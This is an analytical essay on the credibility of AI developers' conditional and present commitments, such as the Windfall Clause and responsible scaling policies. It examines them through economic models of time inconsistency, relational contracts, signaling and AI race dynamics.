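# Ex Ante and Ex Post Commitments by AI Developers and Their Credibility

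## Two kinds of commitment and how they are built

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have made many public promises about how they will handle the technology and the money it earns. Some of these promises bind a company from the day it makes them, while others take effect only when a particular event occurs, such as the company earning enormous profits or developing a new model that can help a novice build a biological weapon. Promises of the second kind are hard to judge because nobody can see whether a company keeps them until the event occurs, and by then the company may have strong reasons to regret them.

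*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI firms promise to donate a significant share of any future windfall, meaning profits so large that only an economically transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. No firm was earning such profits, so a firm that signed would have paid nothing at the time and might never have to pay. By contrast, OpenAI pledged in July 2023 to dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people (Leike and Sutskever, *Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Keeping that promise meant taking chips away from other work from the start, but the research team never received the promised share, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2024).

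Lawyers and economists would call both promises ex ante, meaning that the promisor commits itself before anyone knows how things will turn out. For their own proposal, O'Keefe and colleagues used the phrase in a practical sense, to mean that the Clause should be in effect before any individual firm had a serious prospect of windfall profits. This determines when a firm signs but not when the promise begins to cost it something, and the phrase "ex ante" tends to obscure the difference. The two dates were the same for OpenAI's pledge, but they could be decades apart for a firm that signed the Windfall Clause (in the proposal's worked example, the large payments start in 2060).

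Ex post means after the deciding event has happened or failed to happen, when the same obligation can look quite different. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a longer report on the same proposal, illustrates this with stock options. Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a large block of options in 2005, a year when one valuation put the whole company at $100 million. He exercised them in 2012 and 2013 for a gain of more than $5.3 billion before tax. The grant was absurdly generous judged ex post but probably reasonable pay judged ex ante, even though nobody had changed its terms in between.

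A *conditional commitment* is a promise made now that must be carried out only if a stated future event, its *trigger*, occurs. A *present commitment* is a promise whose duty and cost begin on the day it is made. The Windfall Clause and OpenAI's pledge of computing power were both ex ante, but the clause is conditional and the pledge was a present commitment.

A firm can also decide ex post, promising nothing in advance and choosing what to give once the outcome is clear. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, fear of criticism and nationalization led it to offer the colonial government a check for social welfare. A parliament that taxes a windfall after someone has earned it also decides ex post. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that waiting has an advantage, because whoever decides late can set the terms knowing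 the economic conditions, which a firm that signs early cannot do. The drawback is that nobody can count on the money beforehand.

### Promises triggered by capability

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains models at or near the limit of what existing models can do. These companies test their models for abilities that could do great harm. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards, and a *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on its thresholds and the safeguards that go with them.

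Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) works through one threshold, or "tripwire", in detail. A model crosses it if it can interactively coach a malicious person until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological or similar weapon. The person might have a college education, roughly $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a "substantial" chance might be anything above roughly 10 percent. The developer of such a model may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that a thief could copy to run the model, so well that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it. Since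 a company cannot easily un-train a model, Karnofsky thought this would probably mean pausing development when tests showed that the model was nearing the tripwire.

The general form, "if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place," came into use in 2023. ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models and is now called METR, developed it with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and with help from Karnofsky. A year later Karnofsky called such promises "if-then commitments," a term he credited to another paper. In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), crediting Christiano and ARC Evals with the underlying design. One week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out a general version of such a policy. Under it, a developer should state which observed capabilities would make it unsafe to go on, what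 protections it needs, and how it will test. The developer should also be prepared to pause if the protections are late, let outsiders check on it, and avoid changing the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon had their own frameworks, but these differed in what they required once a model crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI's early framework was fairly strict. The company could deploy only models whose risk it scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could further develop only those scored "high" or lower. Google DeepMind at first published a list of possible safeguards without saying which threshold called for which. As Karnofsky noted in the Carnegie Endowment paper, that left the company to choose case by case. A model could therefore have crossed one of DeepMind's thresholds without outsiders being able to tell what the company was committed to doing.

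In 2024 sixteen companies said they would write similar frameworks. They also committed, "in the extreme," not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. According to Anthropic (2026), California, New York and the European Union have since started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

Conditional commitments spread partly because people who disagree about AI can both accept them. ARC Evals hoped to win over both those who wanted a moratorium and those who thought it was too early to worry. People who expect dangerous models soon will expect the safeguards soon, while people who expect such models late or never can regard the commitment as a testing program. The Windfall Clause has much the same appeal for a firm that doubts it will ever earn a windfall. But a developer that thinks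 the trigger is remote gives up very little by signing, so outsiders learn little from its signature about what it would do if the trigger came.

### The parts of a commitment

A promise can be broken down into several parts. The *promisor* makes it, and the *beneficiary* is supposed to gain from it. The *trigger* makes it fall due (a present commitment has none), and the *duty* is what the promisor must then do. How firmly the promise holds depends mostly on three other parts. The *power to amend* is the promisor's right to rewrite the promise, before or after the trigger. An *escape clause* is a written exception under which the promisor may stop complying. The *enforcer* is whoever can make the promisor comply or penalize it for failing to.

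Here are those parts for the Windfall Clause, as its designers sketched it, and for the first version of Anthropic's policy. Gross world product is the value of everything the world produces in a year.

| Part | Profit trigger: the Windfall Clause | Capability trigger: Anthropic's RSP, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Promisor | A firm that signs the Clause | Anthropic |
| Beneficiary | Humanity broadly, through a "distributor" that receives the money | The public, who would suffer a catastrophe |
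| Trigger | Annual profits of roughly 1 percent of gross world product or more | Tests indicating that a model is close to substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse, or to early signs of copying itself autonomously |
| Duty | Donate a rising share of the profits | Have stricter security in place before training further and stricter controls before deployment; pause until they are ready |
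| Power to amend | As with any contract, the firm needs the distributor's consent unless the terms provide otherwise | Anthropic's board, after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Escape clause | Optional: relief if taxes and donations together grow too heavy | "Extreme emergency," such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent |
| Enforcer | The distributor, through the courts | Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer, who reports to the board and the Trust |

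The two promises differ most in whether another party can enforce them. A firm that signed the Windfall Clause would have a contract that the distributor could enforce, whereas Anthropic's policy has no counterparty. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors, must be consulted about changes, but under the 2023 text the board decides and need only publish a change before it takes effect. Anthropic had revised the policy eight times by July 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer commits the company to the full set of safeguards regardless of what its rivals do.

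Anthropic had a fair reason for keeping the power to amend. In 2023 it was writing rules for models that nobody had built, which it compared to building an airplane while flying it. A promise that no one could revise would have locked in the mistakes of people who admitted they were guessing. But for someone relying on the promise, an open-ended power to amend is much worse than an escape clause, because an escape clause specifies in advance which circumstances would excuse the promisor.

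The triggers also differ in how *verifiable* they are, meaning how far they can be proved to an outside judge as well as seen by the parties. An auditor could compare a firm's consolidated profits with a World Bank estimate of gross world product. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic itself ran the tests that would show whether its models had reached a threshold and decided what the results meant.

In practice, conditional promises often include duties that apply from the start. The heaviest demands in Anthropic's policy applied only to future models, but the policy required regular testing from the outset, and the company committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. The Windfall Clause proposes that firms make small payments well before profits reach windfall levels, on the reasoning that a firm used to paying would find it harder to argue later that it had never meant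 to be bound. These early duties are small compared with the main one, but until the trigger occurs, they are the only part of the promise that outsiders can see a firm keep or break.

### Who acts on the promise before it falls due

*Credibility* is how much reason others have to expect a promisor to keep its promise, given what it will want when the promise falls due. The credibility of a conditional commitment matters even before the trigger occurs, because people are already making decisions that depend on whether the commitment will be kept.

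Employees are one case. O'Keefe and colleagues expected the Windfall Clause to help firms recruit researchers who care about the social effects of their work, and they cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than firms with a poor one. The study concerns corporate responsibility in general, so the figure should not be applied to AI researchers. Still, it suggests that people accept lower salaries now partly because of what an employer has said it will do later.

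Investors also have to judge whether the company will keep its promise, since a large donation or a long pause would reduce their returns. An investor who believes the promise should offer less for the shares, unless they support the company's aims. An investor who privately doesn't expect the company to keep the promise will pay the full price, and will be unhappy if the company does keep it.

A commitment's credibility can determine whether rivals make commitments of their own. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) modeled firms racing to build transformative AI and found that joining a Windfall Clause would benefit them under a wide range of conditions. They also stress that firms must believe the commitments are credible. The danger is more direct when a developer slows down for safety because it expects rivals to do the same. If they carry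 on, the developer loses ground, which METR staff named as one way their own proposal could increase risk.

Governments may hold back from taxing or regulating a company because of its promises. O'Keefe and colleagues count this as an attraction for firms, since a state may be less inclined to heavily tax or expropriate a company that has committed to sharing its gains. The people who devised if-then safety commitments were uneasy about this effect. In October 2023, METR added a passage to its proposal saying that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, after readers worried that the proposal would be taken to mean the opposite. If a legislature waits three years because of a promise and the company then withdraws it, the legislature cannot recover that time.

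O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that merely knowing firms had signed the Clause could ease popular fears about a windfall, even if no windfall ever came. This only requires people to believe the promise, so until the Clause is triggered, a firm that had no intention of paying would reassure them just as much. The firm starts to gain goodwill, cheaper labor and political calm on the day it signs, so it has already received much of the promise's benefit by the time it has to pay.

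## Why the cost of keeping a promise changes after it is made

By the time a promise falls due, employees, investors and legislators have already relied on it, and keeping it cannot change what they did. A firm that considers only its future interests will therefore look for a way to avoid keeping the promise, even if it was sincere and right to make it.

Economists call a plan *time inconsistent* when it is the best plan today but the planner will not want to carry it out later. The standard account, *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), is about governments. In one of its examples, society would be better off if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, protecting them is worth the expense. If the government said it would never build dams and people believed it, they would stay away. But they can see that the government will want to protect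 the houses once they exist, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams.

Patents raise the same difficulty. Once someone has invented a new product, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, but if inventors expected that, fewer of them would invent anything. The law fixes the length of a patent in advance, and hardly anyone proposes deciding after each invention whether to allow copying.

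Kydland and Prescott showed the general point with two periods. In the first, people make decisions that depend partly on the policy they expect in the second. When the second period comes, a policymaker who chooses whatever is best from then on takes the earlier decisions as given. The plan that was best at the outset also counted one further quantity:

(effect of the later policy on earlier decisions) × (effect of those decisions on welfare)

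The two plans differ unless one of these effects is zero. A policymaker in the second period no longer has a reason to count the product of the effects, because the earlier decisions have already been made.

In Kydland and Prescott's analysis, the problem arises even when a policymaker weighs the whole future and shares the public's aims. In their example closest to an AI windfall, some people in the 1970s wanted to tax away the oil companies' "excessive" profits and argued that this would not affect past decisions. Kydland and Prescott agreed, but pointed out that companies that foresee such taxes invest less in new sources of oil.

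An AI developer that makes a promise is in the position of the government in these examples. If people expect it to back out, they will not act on the promise, so a developer can gain from being unable to back out. Thomas Schelling made this argument about bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He observed that a corporation benefits from being open to lawsuits, since few people would lend money to a company they could not sue. In another of his examples, a kidnapper would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim will gladly promise silence, but will have no reason to keep quiet once free. Schelling's solution was for the victim to give the kidnapper proof of a disgraceful act of his own, so that going to the police would ruin them both.

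### When a promise enforces itself

The victim's promise becomes believable because breaking it would now harm the victim. When no court will enforce a company's promise, the harm from breaking it has to come mainly from lost trust. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) models how large a promise the prospect of losing trust can support. In the model, a firm promises someone a bonus for good work, but nobody can prove the quality of the work to a court, so the firm can refuse to pay. If it refuses, the other party never relies on its informal promises again. The firm pays as long as the bonus is no larger than the present value of what it would lose.

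For a duty that falls due once, the condition is

C ≤ δv / (1 − δ)

Here C is the cost of keeping the promise when it falls due. The yearly value of being trusted, v, is what the promisor earns with people's trust minus the most it could earn without it. The discount factor, δ, is what a dollar a year from now is worth today. The right-hand side is the sum of δv for next year, δ²v for the year after, and so on forever. A promise that meets the condition is a *self-enforcing promise*, which the promisor keeps because breaking it would cost more.

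Suppose a firm promises to give away $100 billion if an event with a 2 percent probability occurs. (All the numbers here are invented.) When the firm signs, the promise has an expected cost of $2 billion, ignoring any discount for the delay. If the event occurs, the cost is the full $100 billion. If the yearly discount factor δ is 0.9 and trust is worth $5 billion a year, the firm's future trust is worth 0.9 × $5 billion ÷ 0.1, or $45 billion. The firm will keep a promise that costs up to that amount, but it comes out $55 billion ahead by breaking this one.

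In this simple version, a firm that breaks its promise pays nothing, because it loses the same trust whether it falls short by a dollar or by the whole sum. The larger promise is therefore worth less to the beneficiaries. A promise of $100 billion brings them nothing, while a promise of $45 billion brings them $0.9 billion in expectation. Handing over $2 billion on the day of signing would have had the same expected cost to the firm as the $100 billion promise, and the beneficiaries would have had the whole $2 billion for certain. Real firms can pay part of what they owe and keep part of their reputation, so in practice the drop in payment is probably less abrupt.

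The limit depends heavily on the two assumptions. The table gives the largest self-enforcing payment for several values of each.

| Yearly value of trust (v) | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $4 billion | $9 billion | $19 billion |
| $5 billion | $20 billion | $45 billion | $95 billion |
| $10 billion | $40 billion | $90 billion | $190 billion |

Only a firm that is very patient and very dependent on trust would pay the $100 billion. Patience here also depends on how likely the firm is to survive. Baker and colleagues note that the endless relationship in their model can be read as one that might end at any time. A firm that expects to merge, fail or change beyond recognition within a few years should therefore have a low δ.

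A jump from $2 billion to $100 billion is not unusual in itself. A fire insurer faces the same kind of jump whenever a house burns down, and people expect it to pay because it has collected premiums on many houses that did not burn, a court can make it pay, and it wants to sell policies next year. The firm in the example, by contrast, has made one very large promise and may have little need to make another.

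### How success changes the sum

The condition holds v fixed, but the event that triggers the promise may also change how much the firm needs to be trusted. Because v is measured against the best the firm could do without trust, it falls when that fallback improves. Baker and colleagues found that even a mediocre fallback can rule out a better informal agreement, because both sides know they can turn to the fallback after breaking their word.

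A windfall would give an AI developer an extremely good fallback if it broke its promise and lost others' trust. A company earning 1 percent of world output doesn't need to raise money from investors who care about its character. If its own systems can do most of its research, it also has less need for the idealistic scientists the promise helped recruit. Suppose trust was worth $5 billion a year when the company signed and $1 billion when payment came due. With δ still at 0.9, the largest self-enforcing payment drops from $45 billion to $9 billion. Anyone who judges the promise by how carefully the company guards its reputation today, while it still needs money and staff, will overestimate the promise's credibility.

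Success could also give the company more reason to keep its promise. A company that rich would be a tempting target for taxes, antitrust suits and expropriation, and public goodwill might be its best protection. For a $100 billion payment to be worth making at the same discount factor, trust would have to be worth about $11 billion a year to the company. If it earns hundreds of billions, an angry legislature could easily cost it that much. The strength of this incentive depends largely on whether governments can still threaten the company by then, or have come to rely on it too much to try.

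The cost of keeping a safety promise tends to grow with the developer's business. If a developer has promised to pause when its safeguards are late, and a six-month delay costs a tenth of a year's revenue, the pause would cost $100 million at $1 billion in revenue and $5 billion at $50 billion. The true gap is probably wider, because a model that crosses a capability threshold is likely to be among the most valuable the company has built, and rivals may gain ground during the pause.

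The condition also leaves out conscience. Economists' standard models assume that people are self-interested and rely on the courts, but Hart points out in *Norms and the theory of the firm* that norms such as honesty and trust sustain many real transactions. Founders who would be ashamed to break a promise may keep it even when they would gain more by breaking it. That is a reason to trust the founders, but they may no longer run the company when the promise falls due.

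### What a contract can add

If lost trust is too weak a penalty, a contract is one remedy. According to Baker and colleagues, the parties must spell out its terms ex ante in a form that a court can check ex post. Sophisticated parties regularly fail to do this. The contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers ran to 1,700 pages and still had important gaps, which the two sides covered with informal understandings.

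Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not cover every situation that could arise. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that the owner of an asset makes any decision about it that the contract leaves out. Suppose a contract for sharing AI profits does not cover the case where the firm stops selling access to its best system and uses it only to trade on its own account. The firm will decide what to do with the system because the firm owns it.

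Some gaps exist because a fact is *observable* but not verifiable, meaning that the parties can see it but cannot prove it to a judge. A developer's engineers may all agree that a new model would be a real help to someone building a weapon, while a judge hears two sets of experts disagree about the tests. Contracts that depend on such a fact are hard to enforce. Reputation can still help enforce the promise, since people who saw what happened can stop trusting the developer without proving anything, but this works only if the people whose trust matters find out. If they would notice a breach only half the time, the $45 billion limit in the example falls to $22.5 billion. A safety promise whose trigger only the company's own staff can see is therefore weakly enforced by both contract and reputation.

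Even a complete and verifiable contract is open to *renegotiation*, which Hart and John Moore analyzed in 1988. The parties can always agree to replace the contract, and they will whenever both come to prefer something else. Suppose the firm that owes $100 billion threatens to fight in court, and the organization owed the money puts its own chance of winning at 60 percent. Leaving legal costs aside, the organization does better by accepting any offer above $60 billion than by going to trial. Both sides can foresee this when they sign, so the promise of $100 billion may really be a promise of about $60 billion.

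A contract of this kind can still get the firm to pay in full if the firm also has a reputation to lose. If it refuses to pay, it faces an expected judgment of $60 billion and loses trust worth $45 billion, which together exceed the $100 billion it owes, so it pays. If success has cut the value of its trust to $9 billion, the total is only $69 billion, and the firm will hold out for a discount. The expected judgment could shrink too. Watson remarks in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* that at some level all enforcement is self-enforcement. A judgment is worth something only if officials are willing to carry it out, even against the richest company in the country.

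How much a firm saves by breaking a promise also depends on who owns the asset when the promise falls due, which was the main finding of Baker and colleagues. For example, a firm might promise to pay a supplier 90 for a good that is worth 100 to the firm and 60 to anyone else. If the firm already owns the good, it can break its promise, keep the good and save the whole 90. If the supplier owns the good, the firm still has to buy it. In the model, they split the difference between 60 and 100 and settle on 80, so breaking the promise saves the firm only 10. Similarly, a developer that merely owes money to a charity can keep the money by doing nothing, while a developer that has already given the charity shares would have to find a way to take them back.

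### What a signature reveals

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone knows the promisor's situation, but in reality outsiders have to guess how much a company values their trust, and they may treat its willingness to sign as evidence. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a national leader can make a commitment convincing. The leader can *tie hands* by creating a cost they will bear ex post if they back down, such as the anger of voters who heard the commitment. The leader can also *sink costs* by spending money ex ante that can't be recovered whatever happens next, for example on mobilizing troops.

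A conditional promise of money ties a firm's hands only as tightly as the penalty for breaking it. Suppose two firms are considering the $100 billion promise, with no contract behind it and a 2 percent chance that the payment comes due. The first firm intends to pay, so signing has an expected cost of $2 billion. The second intends to break the promise and accept reputational damage worth $45 billion, so its expected cost is $0.9 billion. Signing is cheaper for the firm that will not keep the promise, and if both firms sign, outsiders can't tell from the signatures which one intends to pay.

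Halac (2012), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, reached a similar result in a model of employment. Earlier models, including Levin's standard treatment (2003), assumed that both sides know how much the relationship is worth to each of them, and firms in those models always keep their promises. In Halac's model, only the employer knows how good its outside options are. An employer with good options does best to hide them, promise large bonuses, and refuse to pay after the workers have worked hard. Workers cannot tell from the contract whether the employer will pay, because any contract that would prove an employer's commitment would appeal even more to one planning to default. When the employer makes the offers, workers find out only when the bonus is due. Halac mentions IBM, which dropped its implicit promise of no layoffs in the 1990s, and the investment banks First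 Boston and Goldman Sachs, which unexpectedly cut their discretionary bonuses.

Money paid in advance is better evidence, but it has limits too. A firm that gives away $2 billion today does so either because it cares about the cause or because it thinks the goodwill is worth the money. Neither motive guarantees that it will give away $100 billion later.

Spending does more to support a later promise when it also makes the promise cheaper to keep. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) observed that mobilizing an army both sinks costs and ties hands, because the government pays for it whether or not it fights, and it raises the chance of winning a war. Security spending by an AI developer has a similar double effect. If a company builds strong protection for its model weights before any model needs it, the money is gone and meeting the safeguard on time becomes much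 cheaper, which lowers C in the condition above. Such spending is still imperfect evidence that the company will keep its promise, since Slantchev also found that governments can sometimes bluff by mobilizing, which they cannot do in models with pure sunk costs or pure hand-tying.

### The case for promising early and leaving some room

Firms will sign a conditional promise because its expected cost is low. If ten firms each have a 2 percent chance of being the single winner of some enormous prize, each gives up $2 billion in expectation by promising to share, and in return gets an 18 percent chance that one of the other nine will have to share. Bova and colleagues' race model gives some support to this kind of bargain. Once the winner is known, the bargain is no longer possible, because the winner has nothing to gain from agreeing to it. Kydland and Prescott similarly argued that a majority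 of workers might choose a constitution that stops them from seizing the wealth of capitalists, because people will save more if they know their savings are safe, and wages will rise as a result.

A firm that makes a promise early knows less than it will later, so holding it to the promise can do harm. A developer might have to halt work because of a test that researchers have since shown to be misleading. Kydland and Prescott favored rules, but suggested making them slow and difficult to change except in emergencies, for instance by having new rules take effect only after two years. With that delay, a policymaker can still learn from experience but cannot easily change the rules to escape a duty that has just fallen due.

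Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied how tightly a person should restrict their own future spending. The person expects to learn things later that bear on how much they should spend, so they have reason to keep some options open even though they also expect to be tempted to overspend. A later self who wants to spend more can always say that circumstances have changed, and sometimes this will be true. Amador and colleagues found that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings. Halac and Yared apply similar reasoning to governments inclined to overspend. They note that no fiscal constitution can prescribe a policy for every shock, so some discretion may be best.

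An AI developer could follow the same pattern by setting a minimum, such as a smallest share of profits to give away or a basic level of security, and leaving itself free to decide the rest. It could also penalize exceptions. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the 2006 results and showed that the best arrangement can include "money-burning", a penalty that benefits nobody. A developer that had to forfeit something whenever it relaxed a safeguard would do so less often for weak reasons, but could still do so when it had a good one.

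This theory is less useful for deciding how high to set the minimum. In the model, a person who gives in to temptation harms only their future self, but much of the harm from a developer relaxing its safeguards would fall on other people. A minimum that the developer would choose for its own good is therefore likely to be too low for everyone else.

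## A promise triggered by profit: the Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause would commit firms by contract to a minimum level of giving before anyone knows which firm, if any, will have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues worked it out in some detail in 2020, though they were not very confident that firms should adopt it. They expected others to change their numbers, which they offered mainly to show that a workable schedule was possible.

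The schedule resembles an income tax. Each year a firm compares its pre-tax profit with gross world product and pays a higher rate on each successive slice of profit. Because the slices grow with the world economy, general economic growth alone doesn't trigger a payment. Gross world product is now roughly $120 trillion, so a firm with $2 trillion in annual profit would owe the following.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | In dollars | Rate | Owed on a $2 trillion profit |
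|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | $160 billion |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% | Nothing |

The total is $170.8 billion, or about 8.5 percent of the firm's profit. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest 1 percent of gross world product, or $1.2 trillion in this example, as the threshold for a windfall. A firm that just reaches this threshold owes $10.8 billion, and the 20 percent rate applies only to profit above it. The firm keeps at least half of every extra dollar, so it never gains by earning less.

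O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history whose profits had reached 1 percent of gross world product. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06 percent. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported net income of about $132 billion for 2025, or roughly 0.11 percent. Alphabet might therefore owe a small sum at the 1 percent rate, but its profit would have to grow roughly ninefold to count as a windfall. Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock market filing. At that pace, its annual cash flow would be $7.8 billion, which would have to grow about 150-fold to reach the windfall threshold.

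### The distributor and the contract

The firm would sign its contract with the distributor that receives the money. American courts don't usually enforce a bare promise to make a gift, so it helps if the distributor promises something in return, such as publicizing the firm's donations. Even without that, O'Keefe and colleagues expect the promise to bind, because courts have traditionally favored charitable pledges. They cite a standard legal illustration in which a donor pledges $100,000 to a university in five installments and dies after paying two, and the donor's estate owes the rest. California and New York also require that someone acted on the pledge, but setting up a distributor should meet that requirement.

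A company's directors also need the legal power to sign the clause. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts give directors wide latitude over donations but require gifts to be "reasonable". To judge this, the courts have looked to the limit on corporate tax deductions for charity, which is 10 percent of taxable income. Under the schedule above, a firm's payment would exceed 10 percent of its profit once it earned more than about $2.3 trillion.

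O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day it was signed, as it would judge a grant of stock options. In their example, a firm in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of earning a windfall from 2060 onward, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounted at 10 percent a year, those payments are worth about $65 billion in 2019, so a 1 percent chance of owing them has an expected cost of $649 million. That is only about 60 percent more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year.

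The result depends heavily on the windfall being unlikely and far off. If the firm had a 10 percent chance of a windfall and the payments began in ten years, the same calculation would give about $170 billion. Directors would find it much harder to defend that as ordinary corporate generosity. The legal argument is therefore weakest for the firms most likely to have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly conclude that a firm's willingness to sign is, if anything, evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon.

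"The Windfall Clause" gives the rising cost of signing as a reason to sign early. Signing early also lets the public discuss how to share the gains before some people are much richer and others resent it. The paper also cites studies of individuals, who tend to give more when they commit in advance, partly because giving up money they already have feels like a loss. These findings may apply to a firm's executives but not to the firm itself.

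A shareholder could still sue when the first large payment came due. O'Keefe and colleagues think a Delaware court would be very unlikely to block the payment, since doing so would take away the rights of a distributor that had done nothing wrong. They add that it would be odd if directors could lawfully sign a contract but not carry it out. But no court has ruled on a contract like this one, and they accept that judges might depart from precedent.

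### Could the clause make the race safer?

Bova and colleagues studied whether the clause would change how firms behave while they are competing. They built on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which each firm has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is c − s, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's s is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. Enmity, e, measures how much a firm minds losing to a rival. When e is 0, a firm is as happy for the rival to win as to win itself, and when e is 1, it considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

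Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ and everyone knows it. The leader then chooses

s = Δ / e

or full safety if Δ is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.25 and enmity of 0.5, the leader accepts a 50 percent chance of disaster, because being more careful would let its rival overtake it.

The clause adds the share of the prize that firms pledge, τ, and a "donation enmity", d, which measures how much they mind the money going to the clause's causes. It uses the same scale as e. Losing the race now matters less, since part of the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins. The clause reduces the effective enmity to

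e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

If d is 0.4 and the firms pledge 62.5 percent of the prize, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the leader can be completely safe. Its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75, on a scale where winning safely and keeping everything is worth 1, so it prefers giving away most of the prize to taking an even chance of ending up with nothing.

Firms can also gain by signing before they know who will lead. In the main example there are two firms, enmity is 0.5, and each firm's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Without a clause, the formulas give an average disaster risk of 23 percent and an expected payoff of 0.58 for each firm. If both pledge the whole prize, they have no reason to cut corners, and each firm's expected payoff is 1 − d. Both firms therefore do better by signing when d is below about 0.42. More rivals make the race more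 dangerous and raise this limit, so firms will accept causes they care less about.

All of this assumes that a windfall always comes with a risk of disaster and that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. Requiring every competitor to sign protects a firm from binding itself while its rivals stay free, but it also lets a single holdout, perhaps in another country, block the arrangement.

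The most important assumption is that the winner pays. In the example with the 62.5 percent pledge, a leader that has won safely gets 0.75 if it pays and 1 if it keeps everything. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and argue that firms with so much to gain from a clause have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit. They call the clause "highly credible", but they tested whether firms would want to leave it partway through the race, after learning each other's capabilities. Usually firms would not, although the leader might want a weaker version, and a leader far enough ahead to be safe anyway would prefer no clause at all. Firms have a reason to stay in the clause during the race because leaving means going back to dangerous competition, but that reason is gone by the time the winner has to decide whether to pay.

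Even moderate doubt about payment weakens the results. If every firm thinks the winner has a 50 percent chance of honoring a full pledge, the firms behave as if they had pledged only half the prize. In the two-firm example with d at 0.4, the average risk of disaster falls to about 15 percent instead of zero. Each firm's expected payoff is 0.575, slightly below the 0.578 it would get with no clause, so the firms would decline to sign. The finding that the clause benefits them therefore holds only if they are fairly sure the winner will pay.

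### Investors and rivals that do not sign

A clause that will actually transfer money lowers the value of a firm's shares. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that investors would instead invest in firms that had not signed, making the more public-spirited developers less likely to win. They tentatively suggest paying the distributor in shares instead of cash. The firm could then raise money by selling new shares with a prior claim on the windfall, and the new investors would lose little. But if the new investors are paid first, less is left for the older shareholders or the distributor.

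How much this matters depends on how close the windfall is. A company worth $1 trillion would hardly notice an expected cost of $649 million, which is less than 0.1 percent of its value, but its investors would certainly notice an expected cost of $170 billion, which is 17 percent.

If every rival signed, investors could not avoid the clause by backing another developer, but competition law may make a joint signing awkward. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of the clause under English law, advises developers and industry bodies not to champion it loudly. A firm that followed this advice would find it harder to persuade its rivals to sign, and would lose some of the publicity that was supposed to make signing worthwhile. O'Keefe and colleagues are less worried about American law, since the Federal Trade Commission has acknowledged that competitors can work together on social responsibility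 without harming competition.

### Keeping profit below the trigger

A firm that owed $170 billion would look for ways to report less profit. It might move its earnings to a subsidiary that never signed, so O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the contract cover the whole corporate group and count its combined profit. The firm might also pay the money out to shareholders first, but a company can pay dividends only from what remains after its debts, and a binding clause would create a debt.

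A signatory might also sell its AI systems to a firm outside the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues think this would gain it nothing, because the sale price would itself count as profit. If the systems were worth $9 trillion to the signatory, with part of that going to the distributor, selling for less would leave both its shareholders and the distributor worse off. This is a good answer for systems that everyone already knows are valuable, but it is a weaker one for researchers who leave before the breakthrough and start a company that never signed.

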